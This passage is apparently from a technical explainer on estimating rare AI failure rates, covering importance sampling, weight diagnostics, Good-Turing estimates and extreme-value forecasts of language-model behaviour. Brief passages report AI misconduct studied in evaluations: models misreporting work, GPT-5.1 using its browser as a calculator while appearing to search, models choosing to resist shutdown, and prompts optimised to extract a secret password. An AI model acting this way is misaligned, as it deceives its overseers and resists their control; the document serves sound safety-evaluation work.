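The best share of test cases to draw from the population with this filter is about 96%, and even that is only slightly better than ignoring the filter. Evaluators would have to know where the failures are to work out the best share. Drawing a larger share from the population protects against a bad filter but gives up most of the savings from a good one.

With language models, the method of mixing also matters. If the sampler picks one model at random to write each whole answer, and picks the original one time in ten, no weight can exceed 10. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at every token. Their sampler can still produce any answer the original model can, but the limit on the weights grows exponentially with the answer's length. With an equal mix, a weight for a 100-token answer could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

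Another remedy is to combine several proposals, one for each failure region. Arief, Huang and colleagues give conditions under which this makes rare-event estimates efficient, but the mixture has to include every important region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) points out that adaptive samplers can easily overlook one of three regions, and proposes components with heavier tails, which search more widely. A small pilot used to find the regions can also miss some. When Reichherzer and colleagues cut their pilot from 32 to 16 answers per variant, two pilots missed an important form of failure, and the 95th-percentile error rose from a factor of 1.84 to 4.52. Adding proposals as a precaution leaves fewer draws for each one. In the driving simulation, one cautious method ended up with 5,644 components, compared with 42 for a method that used a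 neural network to draw a smoother boundary.

Evaluators can also settle for an upper bound on the failure rate. Arief, Huang and colleagues learn a region that contains every failure, along with some cases that aren't failures, and estimate the probability that an input falls in it. Their guarantee assumes that any input more extreme than a failing one also fails. That is plausible for how hard a car brakes, but requests to a chatbot have no obvious equivalent. In the slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) adds that the bound becomes loose when inputs have many dimensions and isn't very useful when evaluators need an accurate rate.

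The last approach avoids a separate proposal altogether. Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics simulations, generates every token with the original model and changes only which partial answers it continues:

1. Start many answers with equal weights and write the first few tokens of each.
2. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Give each group about the same number of places. Copy partial answers in small groups and drop some in crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.
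4. Continue writing, regroup at regular intervals, and finally add up the weights of the answers that fail.

Each of eight partial answers starts with a weight of 1/8. If one looks promising and seven don't, each group gets four places. The promising answer becomes four copies with a weight of 1/32 each, and the four places in the other group get a weight of 7/32 each. If one of the copies ends in failure, the estimate is 1/32.

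Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even a useless one. Their results for one prompt to a small story-writing model show that this guarantees little. The event was a toxic story, and direct sampling estimated its rate at 12.4 per million. The first row of the table is calculated for plain sampling with the same budget of 14,336 answers.

| Method | Runs that return zero | Mean estimate, per million | Standard deviation |
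|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 84% | 12.4 | 29 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 91% | 21.4 | 70 |
| Weighted Ensemble, groups based on toxicity so far | 6% | 18.6 | 48 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best grouping | 3% | 12.9 | 20 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 11% | 16.7 | 37 |

With random groups, the method did worse than plain sampling. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and the toxicity score later. It gave a modest gain, matching plain sampling with about twice as many samples, but the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the rate. Estimates from Liu and colleagues' version of Angell and colleagues' method varied more than plain sampling estimates would on this prompt. The means are weak evidence about bias, because the direct rate comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million and is uncertain by more than a quarter.

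Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling and reused the answers they already had. The lower threshold raised the direct rate from 44 to 289 per million. Estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low, because its proposal was aimed at the original failures. Weighted Ensemble's estimates were within about 2% when its groups used internal activations, and 14% too high when they used only the toxicity score.

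Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a related method that needs no access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies a form of splitting to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. The method keeps the prompts with the most severe results, say the top 10%, generates similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeats. If 30% of the prompts reach the target severity after two rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method can work with as few as 200 model calls, but a small first sample may contain no prompts that lead towards some kinds of failure, and later rounds may miss those failures because they mostly explore around the prompts that were kept. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another language model, so Eshra and colleagues caution that the results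 don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

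## Checks that do not need the true failure rate

Evaluators testing a new system have no reference failure rate to compare with their estimate, but they do have the test cases, their weights and the grader's verdicts. Several checks on this sample can reveal a faulty sampler or an unstable estimate, although most use only the weights.

### The average weight

If the sampler can pick every input in the target population, the expected weight of a draw is Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. Evaluators can therefore check whether the average weight in their sample is within a few standard errors of one.

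In the million-request example, the sampler makes 10,000 draws, 90% from the risky group and 10% from the whole population. About 9,010 draws land in the risky group, with a weight of 0.011 each, and about 990 land outside it, with a weight of 10. The average is

(9,010 × 0.0111 + 990 × 10) / 10,000 = 1.00,

with a standard error of 0.03. Now suppose a bug makes the sampler take only 5% of its draws from the whole population, while its records still show 10%. The average falls to about 0.51, so the evaluators can find the error without grading a single response.

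The check requires exact values of p and q. Evaluators who know p only up to a constant factor usually divide the weights by their average, so the rescaled weights average one whether or not the sampler works.

An average weight far from one means that the recorded probabilities are wrong, that the sampler misses part of the target population, or that the weights vary too much for a sample of this size. The failure estimate may still be accurate. The ideal proposal, which picks only failing inputs, gives each of them a weight equal to the failure rate, so its average weight here would be 0.0001 even though its estimate is exact. An average near one does not rule out errors in small parts of the population. A sampler that could never pick the 80 scattered failures would lower the average by only 0.00008.

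### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal and falls towards one when a single weight dominates. Evaluators usually read it as the number of random draws from the target population that would give the same precision. In the example it is about 10,000²/99,000, or 1,010, which seems large enough.

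Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, work through the derivation and object that the formula leaves out the quantity being estimated and the location of the draws. In one of their examples, the target and the proposal are the same normal distribution, so every weight is one and the ESS equals the number of draws. The event of interest is a value further than some threshold from zero. As the threshold rises, the relative error of the estimate grows without limit, but the ESS stays the same. With a threshold of 4 and 10,000 draws, the ESS is 10,000, yet more than half of samples of that size contain no such event.

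The next table shows results from the same sampler on two populations of a million requests each. Both contain 100 failures, but in the second, all 100 are in the risky group.

| | 20 risky, 80 scattered | All 100 risky |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effective sample size | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Typical estimate, per million | 20 | 100 |
| True standard error, per million | 283 | 10 |
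| Random tests with the same standard error | 1,250 | 909,000 |

The weights are identical because they depend only on p and q, which the sampler fixes before anyone grades a response. Moving the failures from one group to the other greatly changes the accuracy of the estimate but doesn't change any weight, so no check based on the weights alone can distinguish these populations.

For the first population, the ESS is close to the number of random tests the sample is equivalent to. But 1,000 random tests, though enough for a failure rate of 20%, are too few for a rate of 100 per million, where they would contain 0.1 failures on average. For the second population, the same ESS understates the equivalent number of random tests by a factor of about 900.

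Elvira and colleagues suggest a version that multiplies each weight by the quantity of interest, which for a failure rate means using only the weights of the failures. In a typical run on the first population, the 18 sampled failures have equal weights, so this version gives 18. If a run finds one scattered failure, the value drops to 1.04. A value near one proves that a single failure dominates the estimate. But in this example the warning appears only in runs that find a scattered failure, and the 92% of runs that miss all of them get a better score.

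ESS is still useful for building a sampler. Yang and colleagues train a copy of a language model to fail more often and use the ESS to adjust a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. To judge the final estimates, they instead compare repeated runs with independent reference probabilities, because a single sample may miss rare, large errors. For events rarer than one in ten million in GPT-2, a small older model, estimates from 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16.

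### Pareto k

A few enormous weights can make an estimate jump even after many draws. The Pareto k diagnostic from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. For 10,000 draws, it uses the 300 largest. The shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. According to *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), the mth moment of the fitted distribution exists if k is below 1/m, so the variance is finite if k is below one half.

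| Estimated k | Behaviour of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but errors grow as k nears 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, though smoothing the largest weights still gives usable results |
| Above 0.7 | Impractically slow convergence and unreliable error estimates |

Ordinary-looking distributions can produce heavy-tailed weights. In one example from Vehtari and colleagues, the target and proposal are both exponential distributions, and the target's mean is three times the proposal's, which makes k two thirds. Over 100 simulated runs, the average weight still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

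The million-request sampler passes this check too. Its 300 largest weights all equal 10, so there is no tail to fit, and weights that cannot exceed 10 have a finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues also recommend computing k for the specific quantity being estimated. For a quantity h that can be zero, they multiply each weight by √(1 + h²). For a failure rate, the multiplier is 1 for a pass and 1.41 for a failure, a difference too small to change the result much.

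A high k doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong, either. In the earlier example of a system that fails above 4 or below −4, the sampler centred on 4 would have a k well above 0.7, and its estimate would be half the true rate. But k would be the same if the system failed only above 4, and then the estimate would be accurate to about 2%. A high k shows that the sample represents the target population as a whole poorly, which may or may not affect the estimated failure rate.

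### Known totals

Checking the average weight is the simplest way to test the sample against a known total, since the whole population must add up to 100%. Evaluators often know other totals, such as the share of requests in each language or of each task type. They can estimate each share from the sample as (1/n) Σ w(x) g(x), where g(x) is 1 for requests in the group and 0 for the rest, and compare the estimate with the known value.

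Suppose 2% of the million requests are in Swahili, and the filter marks them as risky no more often than others. With 10,000 draws, the estimated share has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. A bug that halved the selection of Swahili requests would lower the estimate to about 1%, which is only borderline evidence of a fault. The failing requests make up just 0.01% of the total. Even for a group ten times as common, at 0.1%, the standard error is as large as the group's share, so the check could not detect the group's complete absence.

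If totals estimated from the weighted sample clearly differ from those in the sampling frame, the selection probabilities are probably wrong. Comparing the estimates with totals from outside the frame can also show that the frame doesn't resemble real use, which checking the weights can't show. This is the case if 12% of live traffic is in Swahili but the weighted sample gives 2%. Even when the totals match, the sampler may still pick the wrong requests within each group. The check is more informative when the totals are related to failure. For example, evaluators could run an inexpensive classifier over the whole log and compare its overall flag rate with the weighted estimate, as long as the sampler doesn't use the same classifier to choose its cases.

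Evaluators can also force the totals to match. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro do this by giving each group a number of tests proportional to its share of the population, then using importance sampling within the groups. The group shares then match the population by construction, so comparing them no longer checks the sampler. Fixing the shares can raise or lower precision. It raised efficiency relative to random sampling from 1.02 to 1.42 on a credit-default dataset with 500 labels, but lowered it from 3.44 to 2.20 on handwritten digits with 80 labels. Fixed shares can take tests away from the groups where an unrestricted sampler would have used them best.

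### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derive the number of draws that a weighted estimate needs. For a failing input x, let r(x) = w(x)/μ. This is the input's share of all failures in the target population divided by its probability under the proposal. The required sample size is roughly

n ≈ e^D, where D is the average of ln r(x) over the target's failures.

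D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. With e^t times as many draws, the expected relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln r > D + t/2),

where P refers to a random failure from the target population. With e^t times too few, the estimate will probably be far too low. Both halves of the result are informative only if ln r is usually close to its average.

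In the example, r is 111 for the 20 risky failures and 100,000 for the 80 scattered ones, so D = 0.2 × ln 111 + 0.8 × ln 100,000 = 10.15, and e^D is about 26,000. The corresponding formula for the whole population averages ln w over all requests and gives about nine draws. The average weight can therefore look right with a sample thousands of times smaller than the one needed for the failures. Similarly, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that, in general, when a sample is too small for a given pair of distributions, the weighted estimate of some quantities has a high probability of a large error.

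Even 26,000 draws would be too few here, since 81% of such samples would contain no scattered failures. The formula gives the threshold only to within the typical spread of ln r, which here is a factor of about 15 in either direction. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition to use instead. As the problem gets harder and the sample grows, the ratio of the estimate to the true rate converges to one if and only if r(x)/n tends to zero for a random failure from the target population. In practice, n has to be much larger than r for nearly all failures. In this example, with 10,000 draws, r/n is 10 for four failures in five. A standard error of 10% would require 8 million draws.

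Evaluators can't calculate any of this for a real system, because D and r depend on the failures they are looking for. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and examine the common practice of estimating the variance from the sample and stopping when it is small. They argue that this rule is fundamentally flawed. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, depending only on the tolerance, at which the estimated variance is likely to be below that tolerance, whatever the target and the proposal. Some problems need far more draws than that, so the rule must stop too early on them. Their upper limit on this sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem establishes a flaw in principle but gives little information about how the rule performs on samples of ordinary size.

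In a more practical worked example, they use 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and they estimate the average weight, which should be one. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even where the actual error was not small. If a sample lacks the draws with the largest weights, both the estimate and its estimated variance come out too low. A small estimated variance is therefore necessary for an accurate estimate but doesn't guarantee one.

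As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose measuring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and comparing it with a threshold such as 1%. This measure correctly showed that small samples were inadequate in the coin example. In the million-request example it is 0.1%, so the sampler passes. They also give a counterexample in which the proposal picks from, say, a million inputs with equal probability, but one of those inputs makes up half of the target population. Until the sampler draws that input, all the weights are equal, and both this measure and the ESS look perfect. The average weight would expose the problem, because it would be 0.5 instead of 1.

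### Agreement between runs

Rerunning the sampler with new random numbers tests whether the reported standard error is realistic. If the estimates vary much more than their standard errors imply, the standard errors are too small. Close agreement is weaker evidence because every run uses the same proposal and can miss the same failures. With the million-request design, there is a 45% chance that ten runs all miss the scattered failures and agree on a rate of about 20 per million.

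If one of the ten runs finds a scattered failure, its estimate is about 1,020 per million, while the others give 20. The mean of all ten is 120, much closer to the true rate of 100 than the 20 that evaluators would get by discarding the high estimate as an outlier or reporting the median. Samplers that learn their proposal should relearn it in each run from a different starting point. Otherwise, the repetition won't test whether they have settled on the wrong region.

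A combined estimate can be accurate despite wild variation. Chatterjee and Diaconis recount how the computer scientist Donald Knuth used importance sampling to estimate the number of paths that cross a 10-by-10 grid without meeting themselves. He got about 1.6 × 10²⁴, with huge fluctuations along the way, and an exact count later showed that this was surprisingly accurate.

### Agreement between different samplers

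A comparison is more useful when the two samplers have different weaknesses. Reichherzer and colleagues build such a comparison into their method, using reweighting to cross-check extrapolation. The logarithms of the two estimates differ by exactly the sum of three errors: any departure from the constant slope that extrapolation assumes, the sampling error in the weights, and the sampling error in the slope. A large difference means that at least one of these errors is large, but it doesn't identify which.

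The 12 tests on whole functions have direct counts, so they show how well this comparison would have worked. An evaluator who distrusted any result where the two estimates differed by more than a factor of three would have flagged four tests. Extrapolation was accurate on three of them and five times too high on the fourth. Extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count on seven of the eight tests that passed. On the eighth, extrapolation was 8 times too low and reweighting was 24 times too low. The rule would have missed this because both estimates erred in the same direction and differed by slightly less than a factor of three.

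Agreement means much less when the methods share a weakness. On one of the 12 tests, Reichherzer and colleagues' reweighting estimate was 0.013 times the direct rate without a graded pilot and 0.016 times with one. The two estimates agreed to within about 20%, but both were more than 60 times too low.

To check an estimate of how often a language model gives harmful answers, an evaluator could compare estimates from Angell and colleagues' method, which samples from an altered model, and Weighted Ensemble, which samples from the original. The two methods could still miss the same failures if the same score guided both.

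In the million-request example, the second sampler can simply pick requests at random from outside the risky group. About 37,000 such tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one scattered failure. Finding even one would show that an estimate based entirely on risky requests is too low.

### Guarantees for a finite sample

Some recent work gives guarantees that hold at a stated sample size without a reference rate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove an upper limit for weighted failure rates. With probability at least 1 − β, the true rate is no higher than

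μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest weight the design allows. The result assumes independent draws, exactly known probabilities under both distributions, a grader that makes no mistakes, and a cap on the weights, which the sampler gets by taking some of its draws from the target population. It does not assume that the sampler has found the important failures.

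The last term accounts for that. In the million-request example, W is 10, and a typical run gives a 95% upper limit of 20 + 13 + 8,608, or about 8,640 failures per million requests. This limit is valid, but it is 86 times the true rate. A plain random sample of 10,000 requests with one failure would give an upper limit of 474 per million.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the limit on much more common failures. Their simulated drone failed in about 1.37% of 100 million random simulations. A million weighted draws gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the standard limit from random sampling. Their learned failure region had missed some of the failures, but the draws from the target population could still reach them.

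Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, work out how many draws any estimator needs to get within a fraction ε of a total, and a failure rate is the total of p(x)f(x). To apply their result, evaluators would average r(x) over the target's failures, counting any value above M as M, and choose M so that this average is no more than εM. The number of draws needed is then M/ε, up to a constant. For 10% accuracy in the million-request example, the average is about 80,000, M is 800,000 and the answer is 8 million draws. The result depends on an assumption about how many of the target's failures have large ratios, which evaluators would have to know or bound in some other way.

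A cap on the weights gives such a bound, since r can't exceed W/μ. The number of draws needed is at most about W/(με²), again up to a constant. That is 10 million for this sampler and 1 million for plain random sampling, where W is 1. An evaluator who knows nothing about where the failures lie therefore gets a weaker guarantee from the targeted sampler than from plain random sampling.

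## What a sample says about failures it has not shown

A sample with no failures still limits how high the failure rate can be. If the rate is μ, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − μ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − μ)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − μ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and μ ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − μ) is nearly −μ for small rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten thousand tests without a failure give an upper limit of 300 per million, which is safely above the true rate of 100 in the example of a million requests. To show that a rate is below one in a million, evaluators need three million tests without a failure.

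The rule assumes random draws from the target population and a grader that catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. For a sampler that favours likely failures, the limit depends on the importance weights. If no weight can exceed W, the sampler draws failures at a rate of at least μ/W, so a sample without failures gives a limit of 3W/n. For the million-request sampler, whose weights go up to 10, the limit is 3,000 per million.

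### New types of failure

The rule of three works for a failure that the grader is looking for. An unexpected type of failure may appear in the sample without anyone noticing, and there may be several such types. In 2026, Williams and colleagues allowed for both problems when they registered a hypothesis about GPT-5.4. They predicted that ChatGPT traffic after the model's release would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour at or above a threshold rate, θ.

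They assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least m = 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most M = 10 new types. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any type at or above the threshold. Splitting this equally allows 0.5% for each type, so θ is the smallest rate that satisfies

Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005,

with the sum running from k = 0 to 9. The left side is the chance that a type with rate θ appears fewer than ten times in N turns. For such small rates, the count nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nθ, and a Poisson count has a 0.5% chance of being below ten when its mean is 20.0. With about 700,000 sampled turns,

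θ = 20.0/700,000 = 2.86 per 100,000.

With m = 1 and M = 1, the formula reduces to the rule of three. Other choices give these thresholds for the same number of turns:

| Appearances needed for discovery | Maximum number of new types | Threshold per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.39 |
| 100 | 10 | 18.2 |

The limit on the number of types barely affects the threshold, but the audit's sensitivity affects it greatly. If the audit needed 100 appearances rather than ten to notice a new type, the threshold would be more than six times higher. There is little evidence that ten are enough. Williams and colleagues' audit found no new type in the GPT-5.4 traffic, which fits their hypothesis, but an insensitive audit could also have found none. In a retrospective test, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which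 GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

The threshold also applies to each type separately, so ten new types that appeared five times each would all go undiscovered under the registered assumption, even though together they would make up about 7 failures per 100,000 turns.

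### Types seen only once

Evaluators can estimate the combined frequency of all unseen types from the types they have seen exactly once. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw belongs to a new type is

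number of types seen once / n.

To see why this works, let type i have probability pᵢ. Type i is absent from n draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the unseen types have an expected total probability of Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Type i appears exactly once with probability n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. This is almost the same sum but slightly larger, so the estimate is a little too high on average.

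Suppose 100,000 random tests produce 200 failures, which a grader sorts into types:

| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Invents a source | 110 |
| Makes an arithmetic mistake | 60 |
| Claims to have done work it has not done | 20 |
| Reveals private data | 6 |
| Four other types | 1 each |

The next failure has about a 4/200, or 2%, chance of being a new type, and the next test has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of revealing one. The 2% implies a failure-form coverage of about 98%, which the evaluators can estimate without the large direct count that Reichherzer and colleagues needed.

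Because only four types were seen exactly once, the 2% estimate is uncertain by about half its value. It also depends on how finely the grader divides failures into types. If the grader treated every invented source as a separate type, the estimate would rise to 114/200, or 57%. The estimate does not show whether the missing 2% consists of one type or hundreds, or how harmful those failures are.

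### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers use the same estimate in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. Each test input is an insect, and its species is the program behaviour it triggers. The rare species already found give information about those not yet found.

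A tester who has found no bugs has no bug types to count, so Good-Turing would put the chance of finding one at zero. Testers therefore count pieces of program code. If an input has to reach new code to trigger a new bug, the chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this limit can be much too high, because one input may run through hundreds of new pieces of code. In their made-up example, the 100th test enters a rarely used part of a program and raises the number of pieces reached by exactly one test from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing divides that number by the 100 tests and gives an estimate of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

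The correction counts the tests that reached at least one piece of code seen only once. The example has three such tests, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the correction reduced the median error of the estimated chance of reaching new code to about a fifth. Both methods still greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug. On four programs with known bugs, the average error was 124 to 3,557 times the true risk for Good-Turing and 39 to 348 times for the corrected version. Overestimating the risk wastes testing time but does not make a program seem safer than it is.

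The estimate applies only to the fuzzer that produced the data, because a different fuzzer draws from a different distribution. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer.

### Samplers that adapt to earlier results

Good-Turing assumes that every draw comes independently from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design. When an input reaches new code, they save it and generate variations of it, so one discovery makes others more likely.

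Suppose a fuzzer has run 999,999 tests and has long since stopped finding anything new, and then the millionth test reaches an unexplored part of the program. If this is the only behaviour seen exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds something new is one in a million. But the fuzzer may create its next tests by varying that input, and one in ten of them might find something new.

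Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the residual risk for adaptive fuzzers. A tester who trusts them may stop orders of magnitude too early. In Böhme's preliminary study, however, the estimates performed reasonably well even with an adaptive fuzzer. Special estimators for adaptive fuzzers haven't solved the problem. When Lee and Böhme tested one on eight programs, its estimates were at least 100 times too low for every program. Two others were too high, on average by factors of about 70 and 30.

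AI evaluators face the same difficulty with samplers that learn a proposal from the failures they have found. They could freeze the proposal and apply Good-Turing to a fresh batch, but this would estimate the chance that the sampler finds a new type of failure, which may differ greatly from the chance of finding one in the target population. To correct this on average, they could add up the importance weights of the failures whose type appears once and divide by n. Like weighted failure rates, the corrected estimate could still be too low in most runs.

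### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Good-Turing uses only the type of each failure. Language models offer more information, because evaluators can measure how likely a query is to cause a failure even if it hasn't caused one yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast risks among far more queries than they test:

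1. Draw m queries at random from a source.
2. For each query, find the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For one specific answer, the model's token probabilities give this directly. For a broader behaviour, sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. A share i/m of the queries scores at least as high as the i-th highest.
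5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
6. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set the share to 1/n. The line gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−e^(−ψ)) converts the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. The largest values in big samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

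Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a failure probability of 1%, the tenth riskiest has one of 0.1%, and the points between them lie exactly on the line. In this example, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p by a third, which gives these forecasts:

| Queries | Failure probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
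| 1,000,000 | 26% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. The second forecast is the most closely related to an ordinary failure rate, because the chance is about 1 − e^(−nμ), where μ is the average failure probability.

### Forecasts checked on held-out queries

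To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results from up to 90,000 others. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. In most tests, the "failure" was producing one specific sentence with harmful information, because the probability of that is easy to calculate.

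A separate set of tests used 100,000 generated system prompts, the instructions that developers give a model for a particular application. The tests measured how likely the model was to choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, without treating the highest ones separately.

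| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence, riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful keyword, share of queries above a threshold | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Harmful sentence, chance of at least one | 19 | 333 |
| Misaligned choice, riskiest system prompt | 1.14 | 1.3 |

A minority of very large misses raises the typical error to 47, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, that share was 86%.

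Much of the error comes from relying on ten queries. For the share of queries above a threshold, averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets reduced the typical error from a factor of 6.3 to 2.4, but an evaluator with one small set has no other forecasts to average.

A smaller test is closer to a real evaluation. Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a relevant keyword. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for using the highest probability seen in the evaluation set. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. They also concerned fairly large probabilities, since 500 answers can't measure a probability far below one in 500.

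### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts for the harmful sentence were too low only 34% of the time, and they compare this with the 50% expected from an unbiased method. The bias is stronger than that comparison suggests, because the highest of n scores exceeds the one-in-n level in about 63% of samples, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. A perfect forecast of that level would therefore be too low about 63% of the time.

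Schwarzer and Niekum show that most of this upward bias is built into the method. Random scatter in the ten scores makes the fitted line too flat on average, and extending a line that is too flat leads to a score that is too high. Even when the true tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is too high on average by an amount that depends only on the number of points in the fit and how far the forecast extends. With ten points, the bias is the same as forecasting for too many queries:

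| Forecast extends to | Same as forecasting for |
|---|---|
| 10 times the tested queries | 22 times |
| 100 times | 460 times |
| 1,000 times | 9,600 times |

These figures are converted from constants that Schwarzer and Niekum published and confirmed in a million simulated trials per setting. For a safety evaluation, an error in this direction is better than one in the opposite direction.

The shape of the tail can increase or offset the bias. If high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, the forecast is even higher. If they become rare more slowly, the forecast is lower and may fall below the true value. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, to forecast four kinds of score, including answer length and toxicity, for 50,000. All four forecasts were too high on average. For toxicity, the error was about three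 times the built-in bias.

### A rare group missing from the evaluation set

The forecast can be far too low when a rare group of queries has much higher failure probabilities than the rest. Suppose the group makes up a share ε of all queries. The chance that it is absent from m tested queries but present among N later ones is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

If one query in 10,000 belongs to the group, the chance that 1,000 tested queries include none from the group and 100,000 later queries include at least one is 0.905 × 1.000, or about 90%. When the test misses the group, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. The fitted line may still be perfectly straight, and no adjustment to it can recover the missing information.

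Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model under test to reduce the difference between the forecasts from small sets of queries and the worst results in larger sets. In their two experiments, the rare group was usually missing from the small sets and appeared about three times in the large ones.

The first experiment measured how likely a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was to reveal a secret password it had been given. The rare group were prompts the researchers had optimised to extract the password. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 57 to 1.8. Ordinary safety training made the worst leak about equally unlikely, but it improved the forecasts less and changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts far more. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from a factor of about 12 to 9. That result comes from three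 runs and is too uncertain to establish any improvement.

The second experiment trained a program to cross a small grid, and the rare layouts were full of traps. The new training reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training (15-fold). After a simple statistical correction of the forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold with the new training and 26-fold with ordinary training. The new training also improved the worst result on new layouts more than ordinary training did.

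In both experiments, the large training sets contained examples of the rare group. The final tests used new passwords and layouts but the same kinds of attack and trap. The method can therefore make a model more predictable on a rare group that developers already have in their data. Neither experiment tested it on a group missing from the training data.

### What held-out queries have in common with the sample

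Held-out queries test whether a forecast from a small number of queries holds for a larger number from the same source. In Jones and colleagues' test on dangerous substances, one model following one set of instructions wrote all the queries for a given question. Any kind of attack that model never wrote was missing from both the evaluation queries and the held-out ones. Jones and colleagues say they did not study differences between evaluation and deployment queries, and that real attackers may adapt to the model.

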